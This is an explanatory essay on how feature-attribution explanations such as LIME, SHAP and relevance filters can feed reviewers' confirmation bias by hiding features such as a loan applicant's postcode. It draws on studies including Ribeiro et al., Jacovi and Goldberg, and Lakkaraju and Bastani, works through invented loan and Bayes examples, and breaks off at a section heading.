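# Confirmation bias from model explanations that highlight what human reviewers already consider important

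## What feature explanations show and what reviewers use them for

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to make or recommend decisions, and they often have a person review the model's decision before it takes effect. The reviewer sees the decision with an explanation, then accepts it, corrects it or passes it to someone else. A common kind of explanation is meant to mark the features that drove the decision. A feature is any part of the input, such as a word, a region of an image or a column in a table. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, becomes a problem when the marked features are the ones the reviewer already had in mind. The reviewer then takes the match as evidence that the model reasons well, even if other features determined the decision.

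In a hypothetical loan review, a model recommends rejection, and the screen highlights the applicant's debt and missed payments. The reviewer would have looked at the same two factors, so she agrees. Both factors did count against the applicant, but the postcode, which the display left out, tipped the model from approval to rejection. The reviewer has therefore endorsed a way of deciding that she might have objected to, and she has no way to find out. The postcode is a model-only feature, meaning one that affected the model's decision but that the reviewer does not consider relevant.

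### How a prediction becomes a highlighted word

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how far it pushed the model's output and in which direction. In some models, these scores can be read directly. If a credit model just adds up points for each field of a form, those points are the explanation. A neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees has no such readable scores, so they have to be worked out by changing the input and observing how the output changes.

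*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method of this kind called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Suppose a classifier has labelled an online post as being about atheism. LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a much simpler model, a weighted sum with one coefficient per word, to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original post. The coefficients are the scores. For an image, LIME scores patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which it greys out instead of deleting.

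The method works because the simple model only has to approximate the classifier near this one post. It can fail if the classifier behaves erratically even there, since no weighted sum will then describe it well. It can also fail if the units don't suit the model being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no choice of patches can explain because the tone covers the whole image. The copies are also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling makes the explanation itself uncertain.

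LIME also limits how many features it shows. Whoever runs it sets the maximum, which was ten in most of the 2016 experiments and six in one, because nobody can read hundreds of weights. Even a standard attribution display is therefore partial. LIME selects the features that best reproduce the model's behaviour, while a selective explanation chooses which features to show or stress using a rule about what the recipient needs or prefers. A rule of this kind causes the trouble in the loan case.

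The other widely used approach, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, treating features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. SHAP starts from a base value, the average prediction when nothing is known about the case. It then adds the features one at a time and credits each with the change it causes in the prediction. A feature's credit usually depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

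An invented example with two symptoms is enough to see it. A model gives a patient a 10% chance of flu before it has any information, 30% if it knows only that the patient is sneezing, 20% if it knows only about a headache, and 60% if it knows both. Reveal sneezing first and it earns 20 points, with 30 left for the headache. Reveal the headache first and it earns 10, with 40 left for sneezing. The averages are 30 for sneezing and 20 for the headache, which together account for the whole climb from 10% to 60%. For *M* features the general formula is

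φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the expected prediction when one knows only the features in *S*. The fraction looks forbidding but is only the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that take the form of a sum, Shapley values are the only scores with three properties: they add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three properties. Two reasonable methods can therefore give different scores to the same case, so the designer's choice of method affects what the reviewer sees.

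Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every feature added. Practical versions approximate them, often by assuming that features are independent, which is rarely true of loan data. When postcode and income are correlated, the way the method divides influence between them depends partly on that assumption, and this affects the postcode score that the reviewer would most want to rely on.

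Feature scores are easy to turn into a picture. In one illustration from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees a short list of symptoms, with sneezing and headache in green as support for a flu diagnosis and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against it. For text, they coloured the influential words and put a bar chart beside them. For photographs, they kept the patches that favoured a label and greyed out everything else. The photograph format omits the evidence against the label and the relative size of the scores.

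### An explanation can convince without being accurate

In their position paper on language-processing models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. An explanation can have either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge reading a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend.

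Their clearest example comes from a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which describes a hypothetical review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer finds the film interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A model wrongly classes the review as negative and highlights "disappointed". The model had learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip its answer to positive. The highlight hides this and makes the error look like one a hurried human might make. The developers had trained the highlighting component to imitate human highlights, and people tend not to give a country's name as their reason for disliking a film.

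The highlight in this example is misleading even though it passes a strict technical test. The first part of the imagined system selects words, and the second classifies the review from those words alone. "Disappointed" was the only word that reached the classifier, but the first part selected it because "Iran" had already determined the outcome. The highlight is therefore accurate about the last step but wrong about the system as a whole. The example is hypothetical, so it shows only that this can happen, not how often. It is still close to the loan case, with nationality in place of postcode.

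Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the maps contained nothing true about how the model worked. Reviewers also cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because someone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so they prefer to measure it by degrees.

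### Judging the decision and judging the reasoning

A reviewer may use an explanation to judge the model's decision, such as whether this applicant should get this loan. She may also use it to judge whether the bank can accept how the model reached that decision and would want it to reason the same way on the next ten thousand applications. Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2016 between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed.

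The two jobs can diverge widely, as one of their own examples shows. An image network's top label for a photograph containing an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar", and the explanation pointed to the fretboard. The label was wrong but reasonable, and they thought the explanation should raise trust in the network.

Explanations can also reveal that a classifier makes correct decisions for bad reasons. Researchers trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it. On web pages about the same two subjects, where the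 shortcut did not help, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained after researchers removed many of the offending words scored lower on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. A reviewer who judged only decisions on newsgroup posts would have correctly agreed with the first classifier 94% of the time, even though it performed worse on the web pages.

Judging a decision and judging the model's reasoning require different information. To judge the decision, the reviewer needs facts about the applicant, and an explanation is useful if it points out one she overlooked. A short list of relevant facts may be enough. To judge the reasoning, she needs to see what the model used, especially anything no sensible person would have used, and a list trimmed to relevant facts leaves that out. In the loan case, the rejection may have been right, but the reviewer was wrong to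 infer from her agreement with it that the model's reasoning matched hers.

People can spot an odd feature when the explanation shows it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of the images mattered, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered the same questions twice, so some of the change may have come from thinking about them again, and the result may not apply to other reviewers, such as loan officers. Still, the shift was large, and it depended entirely on the explanations showing the snow.

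Jacovi and Goldberg, in the paper with the film review, list three uses for highlights, which are disputing a model's decision, debugging the model and taking its advice. Taking advice needs the most care. A user who does not know the right answer may trust the model more when the highlight falls where she expected it to, and less when it falls on punctuation. This is reasonable if the highlight was chosen without regard to her expectations. But if a rule picked those features because reviewers expect to see them, the agreement was built in before the model ran, and she learns nothing from it.

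### Confirmation bias and its neighbours

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the experimental literature, describes the bias as a tendency to gather and use evidence selectively, mostly without realizing it, so a barrister who deliberately argues one side is not an example. People show the bias even with hypotheses in which they have no stake, so a conscientious reviewer with nothing to gain from the loan can still show it.

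The classic demonstration is a number puzzle from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told participants that the triple 2-4-6 obeyed a rule, which they tried to find by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fit. Someone who suspects the rule is "numbers going up by two" will typically try 6-8-10, then perhaps 20-22-24, and hear yes each time. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Every triple that goes up by two also increases, so such tests could never reveal the mistake, but trying 2-4-7 would have. Of 29 participants, 6 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

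Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, interpreted this behavior more charitably. They argued that people use a "positive test strategy", examining cases where they expect the hypothesis to hold, and that this often works well. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", a person who suspected "going up by two" might have tried 1-3-5, been told it didn't fit, and learned at once that the guess was wrong. Positive tests mislead badly when every case that fits the guess also fits a broader true rule, and Wason deliberately designed his puzzle that way.

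The loan model presents the same problem. The reviewer guesses that it rejects people for debt and missed payments, but it also rejects them for having the wrong postcode. Each rejected applicant with debts fits both her guess and the model's actual rule, so she can keep finding confirmation for years. She would learn more from a rejected applicant with a spotless record, or from running the same application with only the postcode changed. Klayman and Ha note that people test more widely when they have plenty of attempts and time to answer, but a reviewer with a queue of files may have neither.

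They also describe a version of the puzzle that people solved much more often. The experimenters sorted every triple into one of two named classes, "DAX" and "MED", instead of answering yes or no. Participants then treated MED as a class with its own rule and looked for examples of it, so they tested cases they would otherwise have ignored. Giving model-only features their own name and place in a display may help in a similar way, but a number puzzle cannot establish that.

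The reviewer is worse off than Wason's participants in one respect. They could have proposed 2-4-7 at any moment, but she cannot find the postcode on a screen that omits it. Evidence is diagnostic, in the sense Nickerson uses, only if it is clearly more likely or clearly less likely when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the display favours familiar features, debt and missed payments are about equally likely to appear whether or not the postcode decided the case, so seeing them should barely change her opinion of the model's reasoning. Confirmation bias makes them feel like support. But an unbiased reviewer who did not know how the display chose its features would also go wrong, which is a reason to fix the display before trying to reduce reviewers' bias.

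Automation bias differs from confirmation bias, though the two can look alike. It is the tendency to favour a suggestion because a machine made it, and to discount contrary information from elsewhere. The two biases can be told apart when the model and the reviewer disagree. Suppose a reviewer expects to approve a loan, but the model recommends rejecting it for reasons she finds odd. Automation bias makes her more likely to accept the recommendation, while confirmation bias makes her more likely to keep her first view. If she already expected a rejection, both biases favour agreeing with the model, so her agreement does not show which was at work.

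Klayman and Ha complained in 1987 that "confirmation bias" meant different things to different investigators. In work on explanations, it can mean any tendency to accept the model's predictions. Experimenters often measure over-reliance, the share of wrong predictions that reviewers accept, which can also rise because reviewers defer to machines, rush or get bored. To show that confirmation bias caused the rise, an experiment has to establish what reviewers believed beforehand, then vary whether the explanation agrees with those beliefs while keeping the model's prediction the same.

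## How a selected explanation can hide a difference in reasoning

In an invented version of the loan case, the model gives each application a score and rejects it if the score is above zero. It starts from a baseline of −0.8, the score of an average applicant. Each feature then raises the score towards rejection or lowers it towards approval.

| Part of the score | Attribution | Display of relevant features only |
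|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.80 | left out |
| Debt | +0.40 | shown |
| Missed payments | +0.30 | shown |
| Short job tenure | +0.20 | shown |
| Savings | −0.50 | shown |
| Postcode | +1.10 | left out |
| Sum | +0.70 | +0.40 |

The full score is +0.7, so the model rejects the applicant. Without the postcode, the score would be −0.4 and the model would approve. Subtracting the postcode's contribution works here because the model only adds up the contributions of its features. If the features interacted, someone would have to rerun the application with another postcode to find out how the postcode affected the result.

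If the designer shows only the features that reviewers consider relevant, the four that remain add up to +0.40 towards rejection, which fits the decision. Yet the hidden postcode accounts for 1.10 of the 2.50 points of absolute attribution, or 44%, more than any other feature. The four visible features could not have produced the rejection alone, because with the baseline they come to −0.4. The reviewer cannot calculate this because the screen shows neither the baseline nor the total. If it showed both, she could work out that 1.10 was missing, but not where it came from.

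Every number the reviewer sees is correct. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) argues that even accurate explanations can make a biased model seem more trustworthy than it is.

Some evidence suggests that people do add up the bars on such a display. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while guessing a model's output from a small table of features. All those who saw signed attributions ended up summing them, often looking only at the largest bars unless the case was close. In an online follow-up with 335 people, the same strategy best described everyone shown signed scores, except those who seemed to answer at random. The researchers chose topics such as wine quality partly because participants would have few opinions about them, so loan officers may read a display differently. But a reviewer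 who did sum the visible bars in the loan case would correctly predict a rejection, and her success would not alert her to the postcode.

### Why the reviewer grows more confident

How much the familiar features should reassure her depends on how often they would appear if the model were unsound. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.8 that the model reasons soundly and 0.2 that it relies on a shortcut. Suppose also that on an unfiltered display, only relevant features appear with probability 0.9 if the model is sound and 0.2 if it uses a shortcut. These numbers are again invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

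P(sound | only relevant features) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.76 ≈ 0.95

In a hypothetical set of 100 such models, 80 are sound. An unfiltered display would show nothing odd for 72 of the sound models and 4 of the others. A reviewer who sees nothing odd is therefore looking at a sound model about 95% of the time, so she has good reason to be more confident in it.

With the relevance filter on, all 100 models produce a clean screen. Both probabilities become 1, and the formula gives

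P(sound | only relevant features) = (1 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.8

She has learned nothing, so her confidence should not change. If she mistakes the filtered screen for an unfiltered one, she will believe about 5% of the clean-looking models use a shortcut, when the true figure is 20%.

The filter also hides evidence that a model may be using a shortcut. Without it, she would see an odd feature in 24 of the 100 models, and 16 of those 24 would be using a shortcut. If she saw an odd feature, her confidence that the model wasn't using a shortcut should therefore drop to one in three.

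Repetition makes the error worse. If she treats a second clean screen as a fresh test of the model, her confidence rises to nearly 0.99, and after a third it is above 0.99. This rise would be too fast even with an unfiltered display, because cases from one model are not fully independent tests. With the filter, her confidence should still be 0.8 after a thousand files. If she suspects a filter but cannot be sure, her confidence should be somewhere between the values for a filtered and an unfiltered display. For example, if she thinks a filter is as likely as not, her confidence should be about 0.86 after one clean screen.

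### Missing evidence and biased reading

A reviewer who moves to 0.95 because nobody told her about the filter has reasoned correctly from a false premise. She is biased if she learns about the filter and stays at 0.95. She can also be biased when the display is complete. Suppose she sees the postcode, decides that it must stand for property values, and stays at 0.8 when she should have dropped to one in three. Her interpretation might be reasonable if she had an independent reason for it, but it is bias if she would have found a similar excuse for any feature.

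The distinction matters to a designer because the remedies differ. A designer can correct the reviewers' premise by telling them about the filter, but they still won't know that the postcode decided this case. Showing them the postcode provides that evidence, though they may still explain it away.

Both problems appeared in interviews with nine people without machine-learning training, reported in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). The participants examined a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. They saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation (the smallest changes that would produce a different result) and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature changed. When an explanation did not contain the answer to a question, participants rarely noticed, and they filled the gap with assumptions about how the explanation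 worked. For example, all nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve, which does not show importance.

The researchers then put all three explanations on one screen, which made the missing information available. One participant used the attributions to confirm a ranking already inferred from the curves, although the two displays give different kinds of information. Another could not make sense of the attributions and kept using the curves. Xuan and colleagues describe this selective use of apparent agreement as consistent with confirmation bias. Nine interviews are too few to show how common it is, and the researchers did not manipulate participants' prior beliefs.

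Their remedy, a chatbot, worked better than the extra explanations alone. It flags questions that go beyond what the current explanation can support, explains why, and then provides a more suitable explanation. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognize unsupported inferences. The study did not include a relevance filter, but it gives some reason to think that people can correct a false premise about a display if someone points it out at the right moment.

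*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) responds to the worry about confirmation bias by noting that human experts suffer from it too, and that the sciences have learned to manage it through careful validation. This is a fair answer to the concern that reviewers interpret explanations in a biased way. But validation needs evidence that could count against the model, and an explanation filter that always returns familiar features removes much of that evidence.

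### Where selection enters

An explanation can leave out a feature that only the model relies on when someone chooses the explanation method, keeps only the top few features, applies a relevance filter, or trains the explanations to resemble human ones. A team can do all of these without intending to hide a feature such as the postcode.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan denial, the first in which a bankruptcy counted towards denial and the second in which it counted against denial. The data scientist would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second, even though the model and its decision were the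 same.

Explanation methods can disagree widely about the same model. Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest for a neural network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words held the same position in both rankings.

When explanation methods disagree, intuition influences which explanation people choose. In a second study, 25 academics and industry practitioners compared explanations of a network that predicted a risk score for criminal defendants. Of the reasons they gave for their preferences, 33% concerned the method's theory or publication date and 32% concerned a better match with intuition. One participant noted that the Gradient × Input method treated only age and race as influential, which could be a sign of bias in the data. Participants chose that method in 7.0% of disagreements, against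 66.7% for a version of SHAP. The study does not establish which explanation was right, and SHAP was also the more familiar tool. But if the network had relied on race, a preference for intuitive explanations would have steered people away from the explanation that showed this.

Educators seem to have shown a similar tendency when they picked explanations of a model's predictions about their students. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that only 2 of 10 preferred the same method for both courses they looked at, and in another comparison only 3 of 21 did. It suggests that they chose whichever method confirmed their beliefs about that course. This is an inference, and one result fits it poorly, because the features the educators named as most indicative matched their chosen method in only 26.49% of cases.

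Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. A cut-off by size would do no harm in the loan case as it stands, because the top three features would be postcode, savings and debt, with postcode first.

But suppose the model infers location from eleven columns, such as local rents and distance to the nearest branch, and each adds +0.10. Together they still contribute 1.10 and tip the decision. Each one now ranks below short job tenure at +0.20, so a display of the top four features shows exactly what the relevance filter showed, even though nothing has been filtered by relevance. This is a real danger with text, where a model may draw a little from each of many words, so a designer should check the combined weight of the features that the display leaves out.

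The loan display uses a **relevance filter**. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, built and tested on people a version that learns from a small sample what people consider relevant, then stresses those features in new cases. Their motive was sensible, since full attributions are tiring to read and human explainers also select, because nobody can follow every cause of a car crash. But they also note that human explainers rarely aim to help listeners find the explainer's flaws.

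An explanation that selects details as people do won't necessarily favor familiar ones. Psychological research suggests that people often mention what was unusual, such as a sudden lane change, and leave out what was ordinary, such as driving at 75 mph on a highway. A loan officer who explained the rejection honestly to a colleague would probably mention the postcode for the same reason.

Developers can also make explanations look more human by collecting the words or regions that people mark as their reasons and using them in training. The effect depends on which part they train. If they train the model itself, it may come to rely less on the postcode, in which case the postcode's absence from the explanation reflects a real improvement. If they train only a separate explaining component, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined film review, the model can go on using the postcode while the explanations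 leave it out.

Agreement between explanation methods offers less protection than it might seem to, because developers can train for that too. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explainers as something to control during a model's training. Developers may have good reasons to want explanations that agree, but once a model has been trained for agreement, a reviewer can no longer treat two matching explanations as independent evidence.

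### Comparing the model's explanation with one's own

The calculation above assumed that the reviewer finds familiar features reassuring. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) offer an account of why she would in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They propose that people understand an AI system much as they understand other people, by expecting it to decide as they would until they see an explanation. When the reviewer sees one, she compares it with the explanation she would have given for each possible answer, and leans towards the answer for which the two are most alike.

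The theory concerns saliency maps, which mark how much each part of an image mattered to a classification. Let *x* be the image, *e* the map and *c* a possible label, such as "toaster". The person's belief that the system chose *c* is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ_c′ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here *P*(*c* | *x*) is how strongly she expected label *c* before seeing the map. The term *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) is how likely she would be to give that map as her own reason for *c*. The sum in the denominator runs over all the labels she is considering.

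To calculate how likely she would be to give the map, Yang and colleagues borrow a law of generalization that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. People extend what they know about one thing to another less and less as the two grow less similar, and the decline is roughly exponential. Applied to explanations, this gives

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[ −λ (1 − sim(e, eᴾ)) ]

where *e*ᴾ is the map she would have drawn for that label and λ sets how fast her willingness to generalize falls off. Similarity is the cosine of the two maps:

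sim(e, eᴾ) = Σᵢ eᵢ eᵢᴾ / ( √Σᵢ eᵢ² × √Σᵢ (eᵢᴾ)² )

For maps with no negative values, the similarity score ranges from 0, when the maps mark entirely different places, to 1, when they mark the same places in the same proportions.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the system labelled a picture "toaster" and a 30% chance that it chose "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.2 to the one she would draw for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one she would draw for "quill". If λ is 5, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by exp(5 × 0.6), or about 20. Her belief in "quill" rises from 30% to about 90%.

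The researchers tested the theory on 89 images, of which an image classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each image, participants chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given. One group of 41 saw only the images, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. To find out what explanations people themselves would give, the researchers had two further groups of 65 and 72 mark the important regions for the true label and for the alternative. The researchers registered six hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported all six.

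In 73% of their guesses without maps, participants expected the classifier to choose the correct label, although it had been right on only about a third of the images. They found the task easy and apparently assumed that it was easy for the classifier too. The maps raised the share of guesses that matched the classifier's answer from about 33% to 47% when it was wrong, but lowered that share slightly, from about 86% to 83%, when it was right. The theory reproduced this pattern without information about which answers were mistakes.

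The remaining hypotheses concerned the parts of the theory. Its predictions were closer to participants' answers than those of a version that ignored the maps, a version that compared maps pixel by pixel with a cruder distance measure, and a version in which generalization did not steadily decline with dissimilarity. Across images, predicted and observed match rates had a correlation of 0.86, though this test was not preregistered. The correlation is a little less impressive than it looks, because the theory takes its starting beliefs from the group that saw no maps, and one group's guesses will tend to resemble another's. The comparison with the version that ignored the maps is a better test of what the theory adds, and the improvement there was reliable (p = .006) but modest.

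Removing the parts of a model's explanation to which the reviewer gives no weight leaves the numerator of the similarity formula unchanged and shrinks the denominator. A relevance filter that does this must therefore increase the similarity between the model's explanation and the reviewer's own, if they had anything in common. For example, a loan reviewer might weight the four familiar features exactly as the model does and give the postcode no weight. Her explanation has a similarity of 0.56 to the model's full attribution and 1 to the filtered one, even though the model is the same in both cases.

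This goes beyond what the study tested. Yang and colleagues used only images and said that tables and text would need their own validation. Their participants also had to guess an answer they didn't know, while a loan reviewer already knows the decision and has to judge it. *CoAX* has since modelled how people read attributions on tables. However, its subjects were chosen to limit prior opinions, so it does not test whether people project their own reasoning onto the model.

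The image study makes it plausible that maps help by departing from people's expectations. A filter that kept only the regions people would mark for the true label would push their guesses towards that label, which was the wrong guess for 59 of the 89 images. However, maps also made participants' guesses less accurate on 33 of the images, and the researchers had expected some harm where the classifier was right but relied on strange regions. A filter might have spared people some of that confusion.

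### Errors show up only against what the reviewer knows

A more general argument leads to the same concern. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish the right answer to a case, the model's answer, and whether the two differ. They ask which of these an explanation can help a person understand if she has no intuitions about the task, where intuitions include any knowledge or belief about the subject, correct or not.

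The paper's first theorem is that an explanation can help a reviewer predict the model's answer if she has not seen it. The second is that once she has seen the answer, an explanation derived only from the model gives her no further information about the right answer or about whether the model has made a mistake. This assumes that the model has already given the best answer it can, so a reviewer with no information of her own can do no better than accept it.

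In their example, an alien who understands no human language has to check a program that sorts articles by topic. The explanation highlights "basketball". The alien can learn that the program links this string of characters with the sports category, but cannot tell whether it should.

A corollary concerns what Chen and colleagues call discovery tasks, such as predicting who will repay a loan, in which people do not already know the right answer. Without some assumption about human intuitions, a person and a model working together on these tasks cannot outperform both the person alone and the model alone. In debugging, by contrast, developers usually know the right answer in the cases they examine and can compare it with what they learn about the model from the explanation.

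People can use intuition to spot a model's errors in two ways. They may judge a feature's relevance, for example that race should play no part in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They may also judge the mechanism, meaning whether a feature pushes the prediction in a sensible direction. If a model treated education as a reason to expect reoffending, someone who believed the opposite might suspect a mistake.

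A relevance filter prevents the reviewer from using the first of these, because the designer has already removed whatever she would consider irrelevant. She therefore cannot catch a model that relies on an irrelevant feature. With the postcode, she is in the alien's position or slightly worse, since the alien at least saw the word. She can still use mechanism to catch a model that reads a relevant feature backwards. If missed payments had counted in the applicant's favour, the filtered display would show it and she could object. But all four visible features in the loan case push the way she would expect, so she has nothing to object to.

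A feature that looks odd to a reviewer can still be a useful clue. In a set of genuine and fake hotel reviews, "Chicago" was an important word for detecting the fakes. The connection makes sense once one knows that crowdworkers had written the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and that people inventing a stay tend to give fewer specific details, such as street names. A reviewer who saw the word might dismiss it, or she might learn something about how people lie. Filtering the word out of the explanation would prevent both. Chen and colleagues suggest adding outside information to explanations, such as how often the model is right when "Chicago" weighs heavily, and a bank could do the same for postcodes.

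The researchers also ran an online experiment in which 242 people judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from two features, age and education. They made up the model's predictions and explanations to control how well these fitted what people believe. For 106 participants, they replaced the names of the features with "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuitions. These participants agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real names.

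The comparison closest to the loan case involved the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They saw the same kinds of profile with the same predictions, and only the highlighted feature changed. When the display highlighted education and the prediction fitted their beliefs about it, they agreed 90.71% of the time. When it highlighted age and the prediction contradicted their beliefs about it, they agreed 83.57% of the time. Agreement fell much further in other comparisons, to 25.00% and 22.14%, but there the prediction itself contradicted what participants would have said anyway, so Chen and colleagues say those gaps cannot be attributed to the explanations.

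So a familiar explanation added about seven percentage points of agreement when the prediction stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not prove the theorems, and because the predictions were invented, it measures agreement rather than whether people accepted mistakes. Agreement was still 83.57% when people found the answer plausible but the explanation conflicted with their beliefs. A loan reviewer who expected a rejection might likewise agree with it even if the explanation showed the postcode, so removing the filter would let her see the evidence but would not guarantee that she acted on it.

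A designer who has to shorten an explanation could choose the factors that reviewers would not expect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests first testing people without explanations and then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. A reviewer checking the model's reasoning would then see the postcode, because she would not have guessed that the model used it. A reviewer who only had to decide about this applicant would see the postcode only if it helped predict repayment.

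## How reviewers respond when an explanation matches their expectations

Several experiments meet some of the conditions for isolating confirmation bias. Some compare explanations with different content, while others compare an explanation with none. They also measure different outcomes, and a display that raises trust or confidence may not improve accuracy.

### Leaving out the features that reviewers object to

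In *How do I fool you?*, the experiment closest to the loan case, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether he would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. One of its rules labelled an African American man who paid no rent as risky. The model predicted 83.28% of unseen cases correctly.

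Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that was a short list of if-then rules a person could read directly. They also produced three explanations of it. Each explanation was a list of rules that approximated the model's answers using a different set of features. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
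|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | included | included | 10% |
| Second explanation | left out | left out | 70% |
| Third explanation | left out | included | 88% |

Students' responses, and the reasons they wrote down, depended mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. Adding the features that students wanted did not make up for mentioning race and gender. Among explanations that left out race and gender, the share of students who responded favorably was 70% without the wanted features and 88% with them, but each group had only about ten students, so the difference is about two people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people are reassured when objectionable features are absent than that they respond well to familiar ones.

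It also suggests that reviewers can use an unfiltered display, since about nine in ten law students who saw race and gender in it rejected the model. But law students learn to object to those two features. A loan officer may object much less to a postcode, and she would judge one applicant at a time, whereas the students approved or rejected a whole model.

An explanation can leave out race and still match nearly all of the model's answers if other features carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value. The model predicts 1 whenever *x*₂ is at least zero. An explanation with the rule "predict 1 whenever *x*₁ is at least zero" agrees with the model every time, although the model never uses *x*₁. More generally, they show that a misleading explanation exists whenever

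L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here *L*(*E*, *B*) is the share of cases in which the best explanation *E*, which can use any feature, disagrees with the model *B*. The term ε_R is the share in which *B* disagrees with the best model that users would find acceptable. The term ε_A is the further disagreement from explaining that acceptable model using only acceptable features, and ε₊ is the most disagreement users will tolerate. With invented values of 1%, 2% and 1% for the first three terms, the left side comes to 6%, so a designer could mislead anyone who tolerates 10% disagreement.

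The three explanations in the bail experiment matched the model's answer in 97.3% to 98.9% of cases. A bank that checked only whether an explanation reproduced the model's decisions would have accepted all three. They are harder to detect this way than the relevance filter in the loan case, because the filter deletes the postcode's bar and leaves a gap in the total, while these explanations replace the features they omit with others.

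Lakkaraju and Bastani describe their study as the first to explore confirmation bias in explanations of black-box models. However, the students who trusted the model did not know that the researchers had banned two features from the explanation. They took a filtered explanation for an unfiltered one, a mistake that an unbiased person could also have made. A warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes, did not prevent it. A chance to ask questions may have helped. Six other students could query the model, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to rely on, but the result fits the view that the missing information was the main problem.

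### Highlights that people find helpful

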